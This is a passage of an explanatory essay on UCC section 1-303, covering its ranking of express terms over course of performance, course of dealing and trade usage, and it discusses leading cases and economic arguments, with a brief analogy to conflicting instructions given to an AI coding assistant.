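# Ranking express terms above course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage, in contract law and for AI instructions

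## What does the Uniform Commercial Code rank, and in what order?

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a set of model statutes on commercial transactions that American states have enacted as their own law. Section 1-303 covers a common kind of contract dispute, in which the words of the contract conflict with the parties' behaviour or the usual practice of their trade. A court first tries to read all of these as consistent. If no reasonable reading does this, the court ranks them in a fixed order. Express terms come first, then the parties' conduct under the present contract (course of performance), then their conduct under earlier contracts (course of dealing), and last the practice of the trade (usage of trade).

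### The Code and the contracts it covers

The UCC is state law, and there is no federal version. The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute maintain the model text. According to the Commission's overview, *Uniform Commercial Code*, they became partners in 1942 and first offered the states a complete code in 1951. Pennsylvania adopted it in 1953, and the other states followed over the next twenty years, though Louisiana adopted only part of it. The state adopted Article 1 in the 1970s but declined Article 2, on sales, to protect its civil-law tradition, according to *Louisiana Civil Law and the Uniform Commercial Code*.

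Most articles of the Code cover one kind of transaction. Article 2 governs sales of goods, Article 2A leases of goods, Article 3 cheques and promissory notes, and Article 9 loans secured on personal property. Article 1, which contains section 1-303, applies to a transaction only to the extent that another article governs it, as the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code restated in *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2024). Section 1-303 therefore applies to a contract to sell apples but not to a contract to build a warehouse.

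Many contracts mix goods with services, and the 2022 amendments to the Code address them. Maine's version, in the Maine Legislature's *Scope; certain security and other transactions excluded from this Article*, took effect in July 2025. If the goods side of the transaction predominates, Article 2 applies to the whole transaction, though other law may still govern some of the services. If it does not, only the parts of Article 2 that concern the goods themselves apply. This classification can affect what evidence a court will hear. TCJL's *Business Court Grants Partial Summary Judgment in Contract Dispute Between Chemical Companies* describes a Texas case in which Eastman wanted to rely on how the parties had performed an ethylene contract and Westlake objected. To resolve the objection, the court had to decide whether the sale of goods predominated, and it found that the sale did not.

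Courts have also applied Article 1 to transactions outside its scope. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Second Report on Revised Article 1 of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2010) lists New York decisions that applied the definition of course of dealing to a construction contract and the definition of usage of trade to an insurance dispute. The bar committee approved of judges bringing useful concepts from the Code into the common law, but it disagreed with the courts' reasoning because it thought judges should not treat Article 1 as authority for transactions that its drafters never considered.

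### The four sources

Section 1-303 does not define "express terms", but the phrase covers what the parties actually said or wrote on a point. Subsections (a) to (c) define the other three sources. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) reproduces these subsections as New York enacted them.

A course of performance is conduct under the contract now in dispute. The agreement must involve repeated occasions for one party to perform, and the other party must know the nature of the performance, have an opportunity to object, and accept it or go along with it without objecting. A contract for a single delivery therefore cannot produce a course of performance. Fifty deliveries in which the seller substitutes a cheaper grade don't produce one either if the buyer has not found out or has complained every time. The drafters' comments on an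 older version of the rule, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, confirm that one occasion of conduct is not enough.

A course of dealing is a sequence of conduct in previous transactions between the same two parties that a court can fairly regard as giving them a common basis for understanding each other's words and acts. It differs from a course of performance in that the conduct must come before the agreement rather than after it. Here too, a single instance is not enough. The contracts scholar E. Allan Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, cites a Montana decision that a bank's holding and paying of one check was not a "sequence". The definition does not separately require knowledge, and Farnsworth thought it hardly needed to, since a party could not help being aware of its own past dealings.

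A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that a party may expect it to be followed in this transaction too, whether or not these two parties have followed it before. Old English law recognised a custom only if it was ancient and universal. The Code's drafters abandoned those tests in the official comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its bill. A practice qualifies if "the great majority of decent dealers" currently follow it, even if a few who cut corners do not. The party relying on a usage must prove it as a fact, commonly through expert witnesses from the trade, and must give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. If the usage appears in a written trade code, interpreting that code is a question of law.

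A party can be bound by a trade usage it did not know about, because a usage counts if the parties work in the trade concerned, or if they are or should be aware of it. In one case that Farnsworth cites, a federal appeals court held a buyer to a trade association's meaning of "first quality", although the buyer was not a member and did not know the usage. With course of performance, by contrast, a party's silence counts against it only if it knew how the contract was being performed.

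Under subsection (d), all three kinds of conduct help a court determine what the agreement means. They may give a particular meaning to a specific term, as in an 1832 English case where a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200 by local usage. They may also supplement the terms, by settling a point the writing doesn't address, or qualify them, by reducing what the writing would otherwise require. Most of the controversy concerns supplementing and qualifying, because a court is then doing more than interpreting a word.

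In the official comments, the drafters rejected both the "lay-dictionary" reading of a commercial agreement and the "conveyancer's" reading, the close reading a lawyer gives a property deed. The Code defines "agreement" to include course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade, so section 1-303 ranks parts of the agreement against each other rather than ranking the agreement above outside material.

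### Consistency first, then rank

Subsection (e) has two steps, and the order of the steps matters as much as the order of the sources.

Under the consistency rule, a court must first construe the express terms and any applicable course of performance, course of dealing or usage of trade as consistent with each other "whenever reasonable". If the parties' conduct seems to depart from the written terms, the court must try to reconcile the two before letting the written terms prevail. Nobody has to show beforehand that the written words are ambiguous. In a comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Performance*, the drafters explained that they assumed parties take their past dealings and the habits of their trade for granted when they write a document. Courts have differed on how far a reading can stretch before it stops being reasonable.

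The second step applies only if a consistent reading would be unreasonable. What the parties said or wrote then takes priority, followed by their conduct under the present contract, then their earlier dealings, then the habits of the trade.

This order settles a conflict between any two of the four sources without weighing them. A short, recent course of dealing prevails over twenty years of uniform trade practice, even if the trade practice is better documented, provided that the dealing meets its definition and the two really conflict. A source that loses on one point can still count on another. For example, a written delivery time may override the parties' habit of delivering later in the day, while their habit of using the rear loading dock still applies because the writing does not mention a dock.

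Subsection (e) also has an exception. Under subsection (f), a course of performance that contradicts a term may be evidence that a party has waived the term or that both parties have modified it.

### Two older sections and the 2001 revision

The present text dates from 2001, when the two sponsoring bodies issued a revised Article 1. Until then the ranking was split between two articles. Former section 1-205(4), which Farnsworth reproduces in full, put express terms above course of dealing and course of dealing above usage of trade, but did not mention course of performance. Section 2-208(2), in the article on sales, placed course of performance below express terms and above the other two. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance or Practical Construction* still shows that text. A lawyer with a sales contract had to read both sections to get the full order of four.

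Section 1-303 merges the earlier sections with a parallel provision on leases. The drafters described their changes to the wording as slight, and the order stayed the same. Course of performance is now in Article 1, so it can be used under every article of the Code, not only for sales and leases. The wording on the effect of course of dealing and trade usage is also a little softer. Under the old section, they "give particular meaning to and supplement or qualify" the terms; under the new one, they "may" do so.

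Thirty-seven states had enacted the revision by 2010, according to the Association of the Bar of the City of New York. Missouri was among the last. Supporters of the Missouri bill said the state was the only one still without the revised article, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary of *HB 34*. Most of Missouri's new sections are dated 28 August 2017 in Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020).

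The renumbering can confuse anyone reading older cases, which cite sections 1-205 and 2-208 for the rule. Section 1-205 now covers what counts as a reasonable time. The official text marks 2-208 as deleted, but New York's legislative site still displays it, including its outdated cross-reference to 1-205.

### The crate deliveries

Suppose a grower agrees in writing to sell a wholesaler 500 crates of apples a week, with delivery by noon each Monday. The last eight deliveries arrived at 3 p.m. on Monday, and the wholesaler knew this and did not complain. Under two earlier season-long contracts between the same firms, the grower delivered on Tuesday mornings. In the regional apple trade, buyers accept delivery on any day up to Wednesday.

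This is a sale of goods, so Article 2 governs it and section 1-303 applies. The eight deliveries that the wholesaler knew about and could have protested make a course of performance. The two earlier seasons of Tuesday-morning deliveries make a course of dealing, and the grower can call other traders to prove the trade usage.

Now the ninth truck arrives at 3 p.m. on Monday. The court first looks for a reading on which "by noon" and 3 p.m. agree. Had these firms, or the whole trade, used "noon" loosely for the middle of the working day, there might be one. Assume that they did not. The express term then prevails, delivery was due by noon, and the truck is three hours late. (The grower can still argue that eight silent acceptances waived the deadline, which is a separate question.)

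If the written contract fixed a quantity but left out the words "by noon each Monday", course of performance would be the highest-ranking source on delivery time. The 3 p.m. truck would then be on time, but a truck on Tuesday morning would be late. The earlier contracts and the trade would both have allowed Tuesday morning, but eight weeks of conduct under this contract outrank them.

If the dispute had arisen in the first week of the contract, before the eight deliveries, there would be no conduct under this agreement to consider. Delivery would be due on Tuesday morning, as it was under the earlier contracts. Under the consistency rule, the earlier dealings and the trade practice can be read together to the extent that a Tuesday delivery satisfies both. They conflict only over a truck that arrives on Wednesday, which would be on time by the standards of the trade but late between these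 two firms, because course of dealing prevails over trade usage.

If the grower and the wholesaler had never dealt with each other before, only the trade usage would apply, so Wednesday would be acceptable and Thursday would be late. The wholesaler could not avoid the usage by arguing that it was new to the apple business, because a firm that enters a trade takes on that trade's usages.

If there is no trade usage either, the Code's own default applies. Under the New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (2014), delivery is due within a reasonable time, which depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action and may be short for ripe fruit. Such default rules rank below all four sources because they apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, and trade usage counts as part of their agreement. The statute of frauds, which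 makes some contracts unenforceable without a signed writing, is mandatory, so neither a usage nor an agreement can override it.

A similar disagreement can arise when someone gives instructions to an AI system. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI acts on, such as a user or a developer. Suppose a principal tells a coding assistant to write a test for every function. Over the past ten sessions the same principal has accepted code with no tests, and the convention in the codebase is to test only the functions that other programs call. The assistant can take the past sessions into account only if it has agent memory, meaning transcripts or notes carried from one session to the next. Otherwise it has only the instruction and the codebase. The UCC does not govern these instructions, since no sale or lease is at issue. Anyone who applies its order to an AI is borrowing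 it, much as the New York courts borrowed it for a building contract, and has to show that the reasons for the order also apply to AI instructions.

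## When can an express term and a contrary practice be read as consistent?

Express terms outrank a contrary practice only when no reasonable reading reconciles the two, so whether such a reading exists usually decides the case. If the judge thinks none exists, the party relying on the written words wins, and the jury may never hear about the practice. If the judge thinks one is possible, the jury hears traders testify and may find that the practice was part of the bargain. A generous test of consistency therefore leaves few cases in which the ranking applies.

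Some practices are easy to reconcile with an express term because they only fix what a word or number means in the trade. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 202*, taken from the American Law Institute's summary of general contract law, gives the example of horsemeat scraps sold as "minimum 50% protein". If both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 per cent as 50, a seller who delivers 49.5 has performed. A Texas appeals court similarly allowed evidence that the trade accepted reasonable variations when an air-conditioning system fell 6 per cent short of the specified cooling capacity. Practices are harder to reconcile when they change how much a party must buy or pay.

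### A minimum quantity in a falling market

The leading lenient decision is *Columbia Nitrogen Corporation v. Royster Company* (1971), from the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Royster made mixed fertiliser and had bought nitrogen from Columbia for years. In 1966 it built a plant that produced more phosphate than Royster needed, so it became the seller and Columbia the buyer. After long negotiations, Columbia agreed in May 1967 to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year for three years. The two main products were priced at $61.25 and $40.90 a ton, with adjustments for the cost of sulphur, phosphate rock and labour. The contract had no provision for a change in the market price of phosphate itself.

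The market price then collapsed, and Columbia ordered less than a tenth of the first year's tonnage. Royster cut one of its prices for three months, but it was still well above the market. Columbia offered to take the phosphate at the market price. Royster refused, sold it elsewhere for much less than the contract price, sued for the difference and won a judgment of $750,000.

Columbia argued that the trade did not treat such figures as binding. Its witnesses were ready to testify that weather, farming practices and government programmes made demand for fertiliser so unpredictable that firms regarded contract prices and quantities as projections and adjusted them to the market. One witness would have said that the contracts were "not worth the cost of the paper they were printed on". Columbia also had evidence of six years of dealings in which Royster, then the buyer, had repeatedly departed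 from the agreed amounts or prices, and four times had taken nothing. The trial judge excluded all this evidence because he thought it contradicted plain and unambiguous contract language.

The appeal depended on the parol evidence rule. In the version that Open Casebook reprints, the rule stops a party from using an earlier agreement, or an oral one made at the same time, to contradict a final written contract, but it allows trade usage, course of dealing and course of performance to explain or supplement that contract. The Fourth Circuit set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial on the contract. It decided that a jury should hear the evidence because one could reasonably read the practice as consistent with the contract, but it did not decide that the quantities were projections.

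The contract neither permitted nor prohibited adjustments in a declining market. The judges relied heavily on this silence and thought it proper to look to trade practice and past dealings on that point. They also found support in smaller details. The contract listed the tonnages under the heading "Products Supplied Under Contract", with no mention of products purchased, and its default clause dealt only with a buyer who failed to pay for phosphate already delivered. A clause excluding any "verbal understanding" did not help Royster, because a trade practice is not a verbal understanding.

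The court's argument from the negotiations is weak. Columbia had rejected a charge of $10 for every ton it declined to take, and Royster had rejected a clause tying its price to competing offers. The judges inferred that the parties had left open what would happen if Columbia refused delivery. But Royster's rejection of that clause could equally mean that both firms had thought about a fall in prices and had left that risk with the buyer.

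### A posted price and a practice of protecting buyers

In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a contract that did address the disputed point. Nanakuli was the smaller of the two main paving contractors on Oahu, Hawaii, and bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". On 4 January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, Nanakuli received a letter raising the price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective 1 January. It had already committed to paving work that needed 7,200 tons, at prices based on $44 asphalt. It asked Shell to keep the old price for those tons, and Shell refused.

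Suppliers to the paving trade on Oahu routinely gave this kind of price protection. Government agencies awarded the largest paving contracts and did not accept clauses that passed on increases in material costs, so a paver whose supplier raised prices after the bid would have to absorb the whole increase. Since at least the early 1960s, the companies that sold crushed rock had held their old prices for work already bid. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier on the island, also gave price protection, covering 12,000 tons for Nanakuli's larger rival in March 1969. Shell itself had held the old price after both of its earlier increases under the contract, for four months in 1970 and three in 1971, though it argued that it had merely waived its rights both times.

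The court also rejected Shell's objection that the habits of rock suppliers should not bind it because it sold no rock. Shell should have known how suppliers treated pavers, since Oahu was a very small market, Nanakuli was almost Shell's only customer there, and Shell's local representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly and sometimes helped prepare its bids.

The jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge overrode the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit reinstated it. The Ninth Circuit reconciled price protection with the written price term by treating price protection as an exception. It applied only after an increase, and only to work already committed at a fixed price. Shell still set the price and could raise it. After the increase, Nanakuli would pay $76 for asphalt for a newly won job, but $44 for asphalt delivered the same day for a job it had bid on in November. In the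 court's view, a rule that the buyer set the price would have totally negated the term.

By that standard, very few practices would negate a price term. The words "at time of delivery" matter most to a buyer when the price has risen since the bid, which is when price protection displaces them. The judges acknowledged that the exception was "broad and important" but thought the term still applied in part, as it did to new work.

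The decision depended on unusually one-sided evidence. Shell could not identify any supplier that had refused price protection to an Oahu asphalt paver before Shell's own refusal in 1974. The judges also had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find the practice consistent with the contract, not whether they would have done so themselves. Judge Kennedy agreed with the result but wrote separately that juries should not derive such a specific term from a general idea of good faith unless it is based on a well-established custom or some other objective standard of which the parties had clear notice.

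Shell also argued that the practice was too vague to enforce. Suppliers sometimes held the old price for a number of months and sometimes for a number of tons. The Code's drafters had already addressed this problem in a comment that the Hawaii State Legislature reprints. Under that comment, if a usage is well established but its exact extent is unsettled, the party relying on it is entitled to at least the smallest departure from the Code's general rules that the evidence supports.

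### A court that refused the practice

Between these two decisions, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of Georgia excluded evidence very similar to Columbia's in *Southern Concrete Services, Inc. v. Mableton Contractors, Inc.* (1975). Mableton had agreed to buy "approximately 70,000 cubic yards" of concrete at $19.60 a yard for the foundation of a power plant. It ordered only 12,542 yards, less than a fifth, because the job needed no more. The supplier sued for lost profits and for the cost of more than $20,000 of raw materials it had bought and delivered to the site. Mableton wanted to prove that, by trade custom, the stated quantity bound neither side and both price and quantity were open to renegotiation.

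Chief Judge Edenfield first distinguished the fertiliser case. The parties before him had no earlier dealings, their contract did not suggest that the buyer would owe money only for concrete delivered, and neither side had a special right to change the price. The Ninth Circuit later called these differences "very minor", and they seem too slight to explain the opposite results.

His other argument is stronger because it does not depend on those differences. Firms often renegotiate a contract instead of suing, since lawsuits are expensive and drive customers away. But they know they could enforce it, so evidence that suppliers seldom enforce quantity terms does not show that they have given up the right. If courts treated this restraint as a waiver by the whole industry, firms could no longer use contracts to settle in advance who bears the risk of a change in the market.

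Edenfield did accept that trade practice could explain particular terms and show how much variation a trade tolerates, as in the air-conditioning case. But he would presume that the parties meant to keep to their price and quantity, and he would require the written contract to include any right to make a major departure from them. He thought "approximately" allowed for slight variation, but not for a shortfall of more than 57,000 yards.

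### The competing tests applied to one contract

These decisions use different tests of consistency. Under the Fourth Circuit's silence test, a practice is consistent if the contract does not address the point the practice covers. The answer therefore depends on how the court describes that point. Royster's contract did not mention falling markets, but it did set a minimum tonnage. In a 1969 New York case that the Ninth Circuit discusses, a petrol franchise allowed either side to end the agreement on 90 days' notice, and the dealer wanted to prove a trade custom that the oil company needed a good reason to end it. The clause did not mention reasons, but the judge held that it covered the whole subject of termination and refused to add the custom.

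Under the exception test, which the Ninth Circuit applied to Shell's price term, a practice is consistent with an express term if it leaves the term with some effect. The test owes much to earlier cases about oral side agreements, which *Section 2-202* (Wittenberg, 1978) examines. In a 1966 New York case, a stockholder had given a food company an unconditional written option to buy his stock for about $5.5 million. The court let him try to prove an oral understanding that the company would use the option only if he sought a higher offer elsewhere. It said that an inconsistent side term must "contradict or negate" a written one. A Connecticut court used the same test to allow evidence that "500 Gross Ton" meant up to 500 tons. Edenfield thought this plainly wrong, because a buyer who needed all 500 tons and had to find the rest elsewhere would see an obvious inconsistency.

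Wittenberg preferred a stricter test from a 1977 Maryland case. A customer had cancelled an order to supply and install carpet in a group of apartments. It offered five earlier documents to show that either firm could cancel in their dealings with each other. The written contract had no cancellation clause, so the documents did not contradict it. The court still refused them because it required "reasonable harmony" with the parties' obligations as well as their words. A right to cancel at will did not fit a contract that obliged the supplier to prepare extensively.

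The strictest approach is Edenfield's plain-words test, under which a practice fails if it contradicts a clear price or quantity.

The apple contract can show how much these tests differ. The grower has promised 500 crates a week. Suppose the price is $20 a crate. In October the market price drops to $12, and the wholesaler takes only 300 crates. The wholesaler proves a trade usage that lets buyers cut their orders by up to two-fifths in any week when the market price is below $15. The grower has hired pickers and rented cold storage for the full 500.

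The wholesaler wins on the silence test because the contract does not mention falling prices. It also wins on the exception test because it must still take 500 crates in an ordinary week and 300 in a bad one. The grower has a good argument on the harmony test because it paid to prepare for crates that the wholesaler now refuses, although a grower who knew of the usage could have planned for 300. The grower wins on the plain-words test because 300 is not a tolerable variation on 500.

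Suppose the usage is broader and lets buyers take as few crates as they like whenever the market price is below the contract price. This is close to the practice Columbia wanted to prove. The wholesaler still wins on the silence test but should lose on the exception test. It would be bound to take 500 crates only when the market price was at or above the contract price, and then it would want them anyway, so the promise would no longer protect the grower against a fall in prices.

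In *Efficient Contextualism*, Gerhart and Kostritsky (2015) argue that courts should ask each party for facts showing that its reading creates the larger total gain from the contract, rather than choose a method of interpretation in advance. In the apple case, the court might ask whether the grower or the wholesaler could handle a glut at lower cost, and which could more easily have raised the question before signing.

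The parties can avoid the dispute with a clause requiring the wholesaler to take 500 crates every week "whatever the market price and whatever the custom of the trade". The practice is then inconsistent with the clause under every test. But general wording may not be enough. In a 1961 Pennsylvania case, the president of a car dealership guaranteed a customer's loan and waived "all notices whatsoever". By custom, banks told dealers when the insurance on a damaged car had been cancelled. According to the Ninth Circuit, the Pennsylvania court held that the bank still had to give this notice because its printed form did not specifically mention the custom.

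### Does a lenient test let practice override the text?

Critics object that the lenient decisions use interpretation to reach a result the ranking forbids. Under the exception test, a practice can prevail over the written words unless it negates them entirely. The treatise writers White and Summers concluded that the rule putting express terms first "really cannot be taken at face value". In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit conceded that this view conflicted with the Code's wording but called it a realistic account of what some cases allow.

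The burden falls mainly on parties who want an unusual bargain. Goetz and Scott (1985) argued in *The Limits of Expanded Choice* that as courts derive more terms, and more refined ones, from how firms usually behave, contracting out of those terms becomes harder and more expensive. Courts are also more likely to misread wording that a party writes itself. Edenfield predicted that firms would respond by adding another standard clause that excluded trade custom altogether. Courts would then lose a useful guide to the meaning of ordinary terms.

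Defenders of the lenient decisions reply that people who write contracts leave out whatever their readers already assume, as the Code's drafters recognised. The asphalt case has good evidence of this. Chevron's contract with Nanakuli's rival tied the price to one Chevron set and did not mention price protection, yet Chevron had given that protection for years. The rock suppliers had not put it in their contracts with Nanakuli either. Leaving price protection out of a contract on Oahu was therefore no sign that the parties had decided against it. People also tend to write in general terms without noticing every case their words cover. A comment to the Restatement, also in Open Casebook, gives this as a reason to treat a specific written term as an exception to a general one. Price protection qualified Shell's price term in much the same way.

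This reply works only if the practice was part of the background to the contract in dispute. R. W. Kirst, a legal scholar whom the Ninth Circuit quoted at length, thought the judges in the fertiliser case had not checked this carefully enough. Royster and Columbia had negotiated in detail over three years of output from a major new plant. Kirst wanted to know whether the trade treated contracts like theirs as estimates, or only short-term deals and printed forms, in which case the practice was irrelevant.

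The testimony in the fertiliser case also leaves room for Edenfield's worry about restraint. The Fourth Circuit quoted one witness who described the buyer as bound "morally" to take the tonnage if he used it. A witness also testified to never having heard of such a contract being legally enforced. People in the trade might talk this way because they do not regard a short order as a breach, or because they regard it as a breach but forgive it. The asphalt evidence is less ambiguous. Pavers on Oahu put the old price into fixed bids that they could not raise later, which would have been reckless if price protection were a favour that suppliers could withdraw at any time.

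## Why do express terms come first, and who disputes it?

Judges who admit evidence of a trade practice and judges who exclude it usually both claim to be giving effect to what the parties agreed, but they disagree about which evidence shows it. Defenders of the statutory order argue that the parties' words are the best evidence of their agreement, that firms need a dependable way to opt out of custom, and that a fixed order makes disputes cheaper to settle. These are good reasons to take the words seriously, but each supports a slightly different rule from the one in section 1-303.

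### Closeness to the bargain

The most common argument for the order is that sources closer to the disputed contract are better evidence. Goetz and Scott explain that the parties' own conduct outranks the habits of their trade on the assumption that the parties know best what they meant and that their actions are the best indication of it. A trade usage shows how apple growers generally behave. Two earlier seasons of deliveries show how one grower and one wholesaler behaved towards each other, and eight deliveries under the present contract show how they behave now.

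The Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies the same reasoning to words, and its section 203 repeats the Code's order. In the comments that Open Casebook reprints, the drafters observed that people often depart from the general usage of a word. They may also depart from a trade usage or change their own pattern without legal penalty. If a grower who has always delivered on Tuesdays signs a contract for Monday at noon, the most likely explanation is that someone wanted to change the schedule.

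This explains why express terms outrank earlier dealings and trade usage. It is less clear why they should outrank course of performance, because a comment to section 202 describes the parties' action under a contract as "often the strongest evidence of their meaning". The drafters answer that conduct may reveal what the parties meant, but may also come from a mistake, an oversight, a waiver or a modification.

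Two of their illustrations show the difference. In one, a firm agrees to pay monthly royalties for a secret antiseptic formula. Medical journals publish the formula fifty years later, but the firm keeps paying for another 25 years before arguing that its duty to pay ended when the formula stopped being secret. Its payments count strongly against that argument. In the other, several railroads agree to share the expenses of another line on a "wheelage basis", and for some years they pay in proportion to the stock they own. The payments don't support reading "wheelage" that way, because stock ownership has so little to do with any possible meaning of the word. Conduct can therefore help a court choose only among meanings that the words could have.

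The closest sources also tend to be the smallest samples. Goetz and Scott point out that courts usually infer a trade practice from a large body of behaviour, while a pattern between two parties may rest on very few occasions. An observer may find it hard to tell such a pattern from a coincidence. Someone trying only to work out what the parties meant would consider both how close the evidence is and how much of it there is. Once a pattern meets its statutory definition, however, the statute ranks it by closeness alone.

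A recent experiment gives some idea of how much convention and the contract's text each reveal about a missing term. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) took real contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one stating what should happen if a given event occurred. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the missing term, then tried to predict the term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, practising lawyers recovered 59 per cent of the terms, and large language models recovered 88 per cent. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

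An estimated two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals are structured, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Convention is evidently a much better guide to ordinary deals than to odd ones, so a written term is most informative when it departs from convention. This supports putting express terms first when the two conflict, which is when the ranking matters. But the experiment treated whatever the parties had written as the correct answer, so it cannot show how often written terms fail to record what people meant, as the losing side in these disputes commonly alleges.

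### Some express terms are closer than others

If closeness justifies the order, it should matter how a term got into the contract. Section 203 takes some account of this by giving specific and exact terms greater weight than general language, and separately negotiated or added terms greater weight than standardised ones. In the drafters' example, an agent types a detailed letter beginning "We offer" on office stationery. A line printed at the bottom makes all contracts subject to the approval of the executive office, and the agent types over part of it. A jury may find that the printed line was not part of the letter.

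The same drafters acknowledged in a comment to section 211 that customers do not ordinarily read standard terms, and that the firms using the forms do not expect them to. An unread clause is poor evidence of what both parties had in mind. Suppose that "by noon each Monday" came from a form the wholesaler bought years ago, which neither firm had read. The eight afternoon deliveries that both firms watched would be better evidence of their understanding than the clause. But if the wholesaler's manager had written the words in by hand after explaining that the shops collect their fruit at one o'clock, the clause would be much better evidence than the deliveries. Section 1-303 ranks the clause above the deliveries in both cases.

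The Restatement is more flexible here because section 203 gives express terms "greater weight", whereas under the Code they "prevail". The drafters added that the preferences apply only in choosing among reasonable interpretations and do not override evidence of what the parties meant. A court following the Restatement could therefore give the handwritten noon more weight than the printed one. American law already contains a weaker version of the ranking, which guides a judgment about meaning but does not settle it.

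### Opting out of custom

The argument from opting out is that firms need a way to reject a custom, and they have one only if courts let their words displace it. It does not depend on words being good evidence. Goetz and Scott call the optimistic version of this idea the Expanded Choice postulate. Under this postulate, the law supplies ready-made terms drawn from custom and general rules, which saves most parties from writing their own. Anyone who dislikes those terms can write others and is no worse off.

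They doubted that opting out was so easy, because an express term can either add detail to the ready-made terms or replace them. It is often unclear from the words which the parties intended, and courts mistake each for the other.

In a 1975 Pennsylvania case, a court treated a contract term that supplemented the law's default protection as replacing it. A long-term contract let the seller pass on increases in its costs up to a ceiling. Costs then rose far more than anyone had foreseen, and the seller asked the court to excuse it from performing, as contract law sometimes does after an unforeseeable event. The court refused because it inferred from the ceiling that the seller had agreed to bear the risk of any larger increase. Without the clause, the seller might have been excused.

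A court makes the opposite mistake when it reads words meant to exclude a custom as compatible with it. Goetz and Scott thought the consistency rule encouraged this, since there is "almost always some contextual argument" for reconciling a term with a practice. Putting express terms first makes this mistake less likely but the other more likely, because a court that is quick to read every clause as overriding custom will exclude customs the parties wanted to keep. Someone worried about both mistakes would want parties to have clearer ways to signal their intent, which a general preference for text does not provide.

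Goetz and Scott call such signals "invocations", phrases with a fixed legal effect. A seller who writes "as is" tells the buyer, and any later court, that the buyer takes the whole risk of poor quality. These phrases can lose their effect if lawyers copy them into every document, as happened with "signed and sealed". Courts also do not always apply their usual meaning. In 1980 the Fourth Circuit let the parties' course of performance vary the meaning of "F.A.S.", a shipping term that normally makes the seller pay the charges for unloading and storage.

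Parties may also choose wording that courts reliably enforce over wording that says what they mean. Goetz and Scott quote a 1983 letter to a computer magazine in which the president of a software company defended its forbidding licence agreement. The company had copied the wording from a larger firm that had used it successfully against software pirates. The president wrote that most software houses were willing to be less restrictive in practice. The licence was poor evidence of how the company meant to treat its customers, because the company chose it expecting courts to enforce it. The argument from opting out can therefore undermine the argument from closeness, since the more confidently courts enforce certain words, the more reason parties have to use them in deals they do not fit.

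The argument also supports only part of the ranking. A party may want to escape trade usage and earlier dealings because they already exist when the parties sign, but course of performance comes later. Ranking express terms above it requires a further reason, such as Judge Edenfield's concern in the concrete case that a firm should be able to overlook a breach without losing its rights.

### The cost of disputes

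Schwartz and Scott (2010), in *Contract Interpretation Redux*, make the best-known economic case for relying on the text. They accept that a court which hears more evidence is more likely to interpret a contract correctly, but argue that accuracy costs money. Parties could reduce mistakes by writing down their intentions in more detail, and courts could do so by hearing more witnesses, but nobody would want to pay for unlimited amounts of either. Commercial parties bear the costs and get the benefits, so Schwartz and Scott argue that courts should make the trade-off the parties would make.

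They argue that most firms would choose a narrow body of evidence, mainly the contract itself. They assume that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that firms care about the average result and not about how much individual results vary. Imagine a supplier with 100 similar disputes. Courts that read only the contract award it $20,000 too much in half of them and $20,000 too little in the other half. Full hearings would produce the right award every time but would cost the supplier $15,000 per dispute. Because the mistakes cancel out, the supplier would spend $1.5 million on full hearings and gain nothing.

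The result depends on the mistakes being evenly spread. They do not cancel out if one side wrote the form and the text alone tends to favour that side. Nor do they average out for a small grower whose whole year depends on one contract. Schwartz and Scott confine their theory to contracts between business firms, and it works best for large firms that negotiate many contracts.

They also argue that plain meaning discourages opportunism. Suppose a buyer agrees to take "a minimum of 2000 units", then refuses to take that many and claims that the industry treats a minimum as an estimate. If courts presume that words have their ordinary meaning, firms that want the industry meaning have to write it into the contract. A buyer then gains little by claiming a trade usage after prices fall.

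Schwartz and Scott would have the court read the whole contract, along with the pleadings and briefs on what the parties did. They reject the accusation, which critics often make, that they want judges to decide cases with a dictionary. The narrow inquiry is only a default, and parties could ask for a broader one. But the court would normally exclude evidence of earlier negotiations, as well as the three kinds of evidence that section 1-303 brings in: practice under the disputed contract, practice under previous contracts, and custom.

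Schwartz and Scott's argument is therefore a poor defence of section 1-303, and it better supports a stricter rule than the Code's. By the time a court applies the ranking, it has already heard about the dealings and the trade practice and tried to reconcile them with the text, and the parties have paid for the witnesses. The ranking saves them an argument about how much each source should count, but keeping the evidence out would save them more.

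There are also economic arguments on the other side. Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, models a method of interpretation as a function that turns the written contract into the contract that will govern the parties. Enforcing the contract as written is the special case in which the function changes nothing. Shavell proves that interpretation is better than enforcing contracts as written, because it can improve an imperfect contract and parties who expect it can write simpler ones. Excluding context may save money in court only by making everyone spend more on drafting, including the many parties who never have a dispute.

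Bayern (2016) accepts that courts should follow the parties' preference for text or context, but argues that a court needs context to find out which they preferred. Schwartz and Scott would instead presume that the parties prefer text unless they say otherwise. Scott later took a more qualified position in *Text and Context* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2014), arguing that the right mix of text and context depends on how uncertain the business is and how many traders are in the market.

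### Zamir's inverted hierarchy

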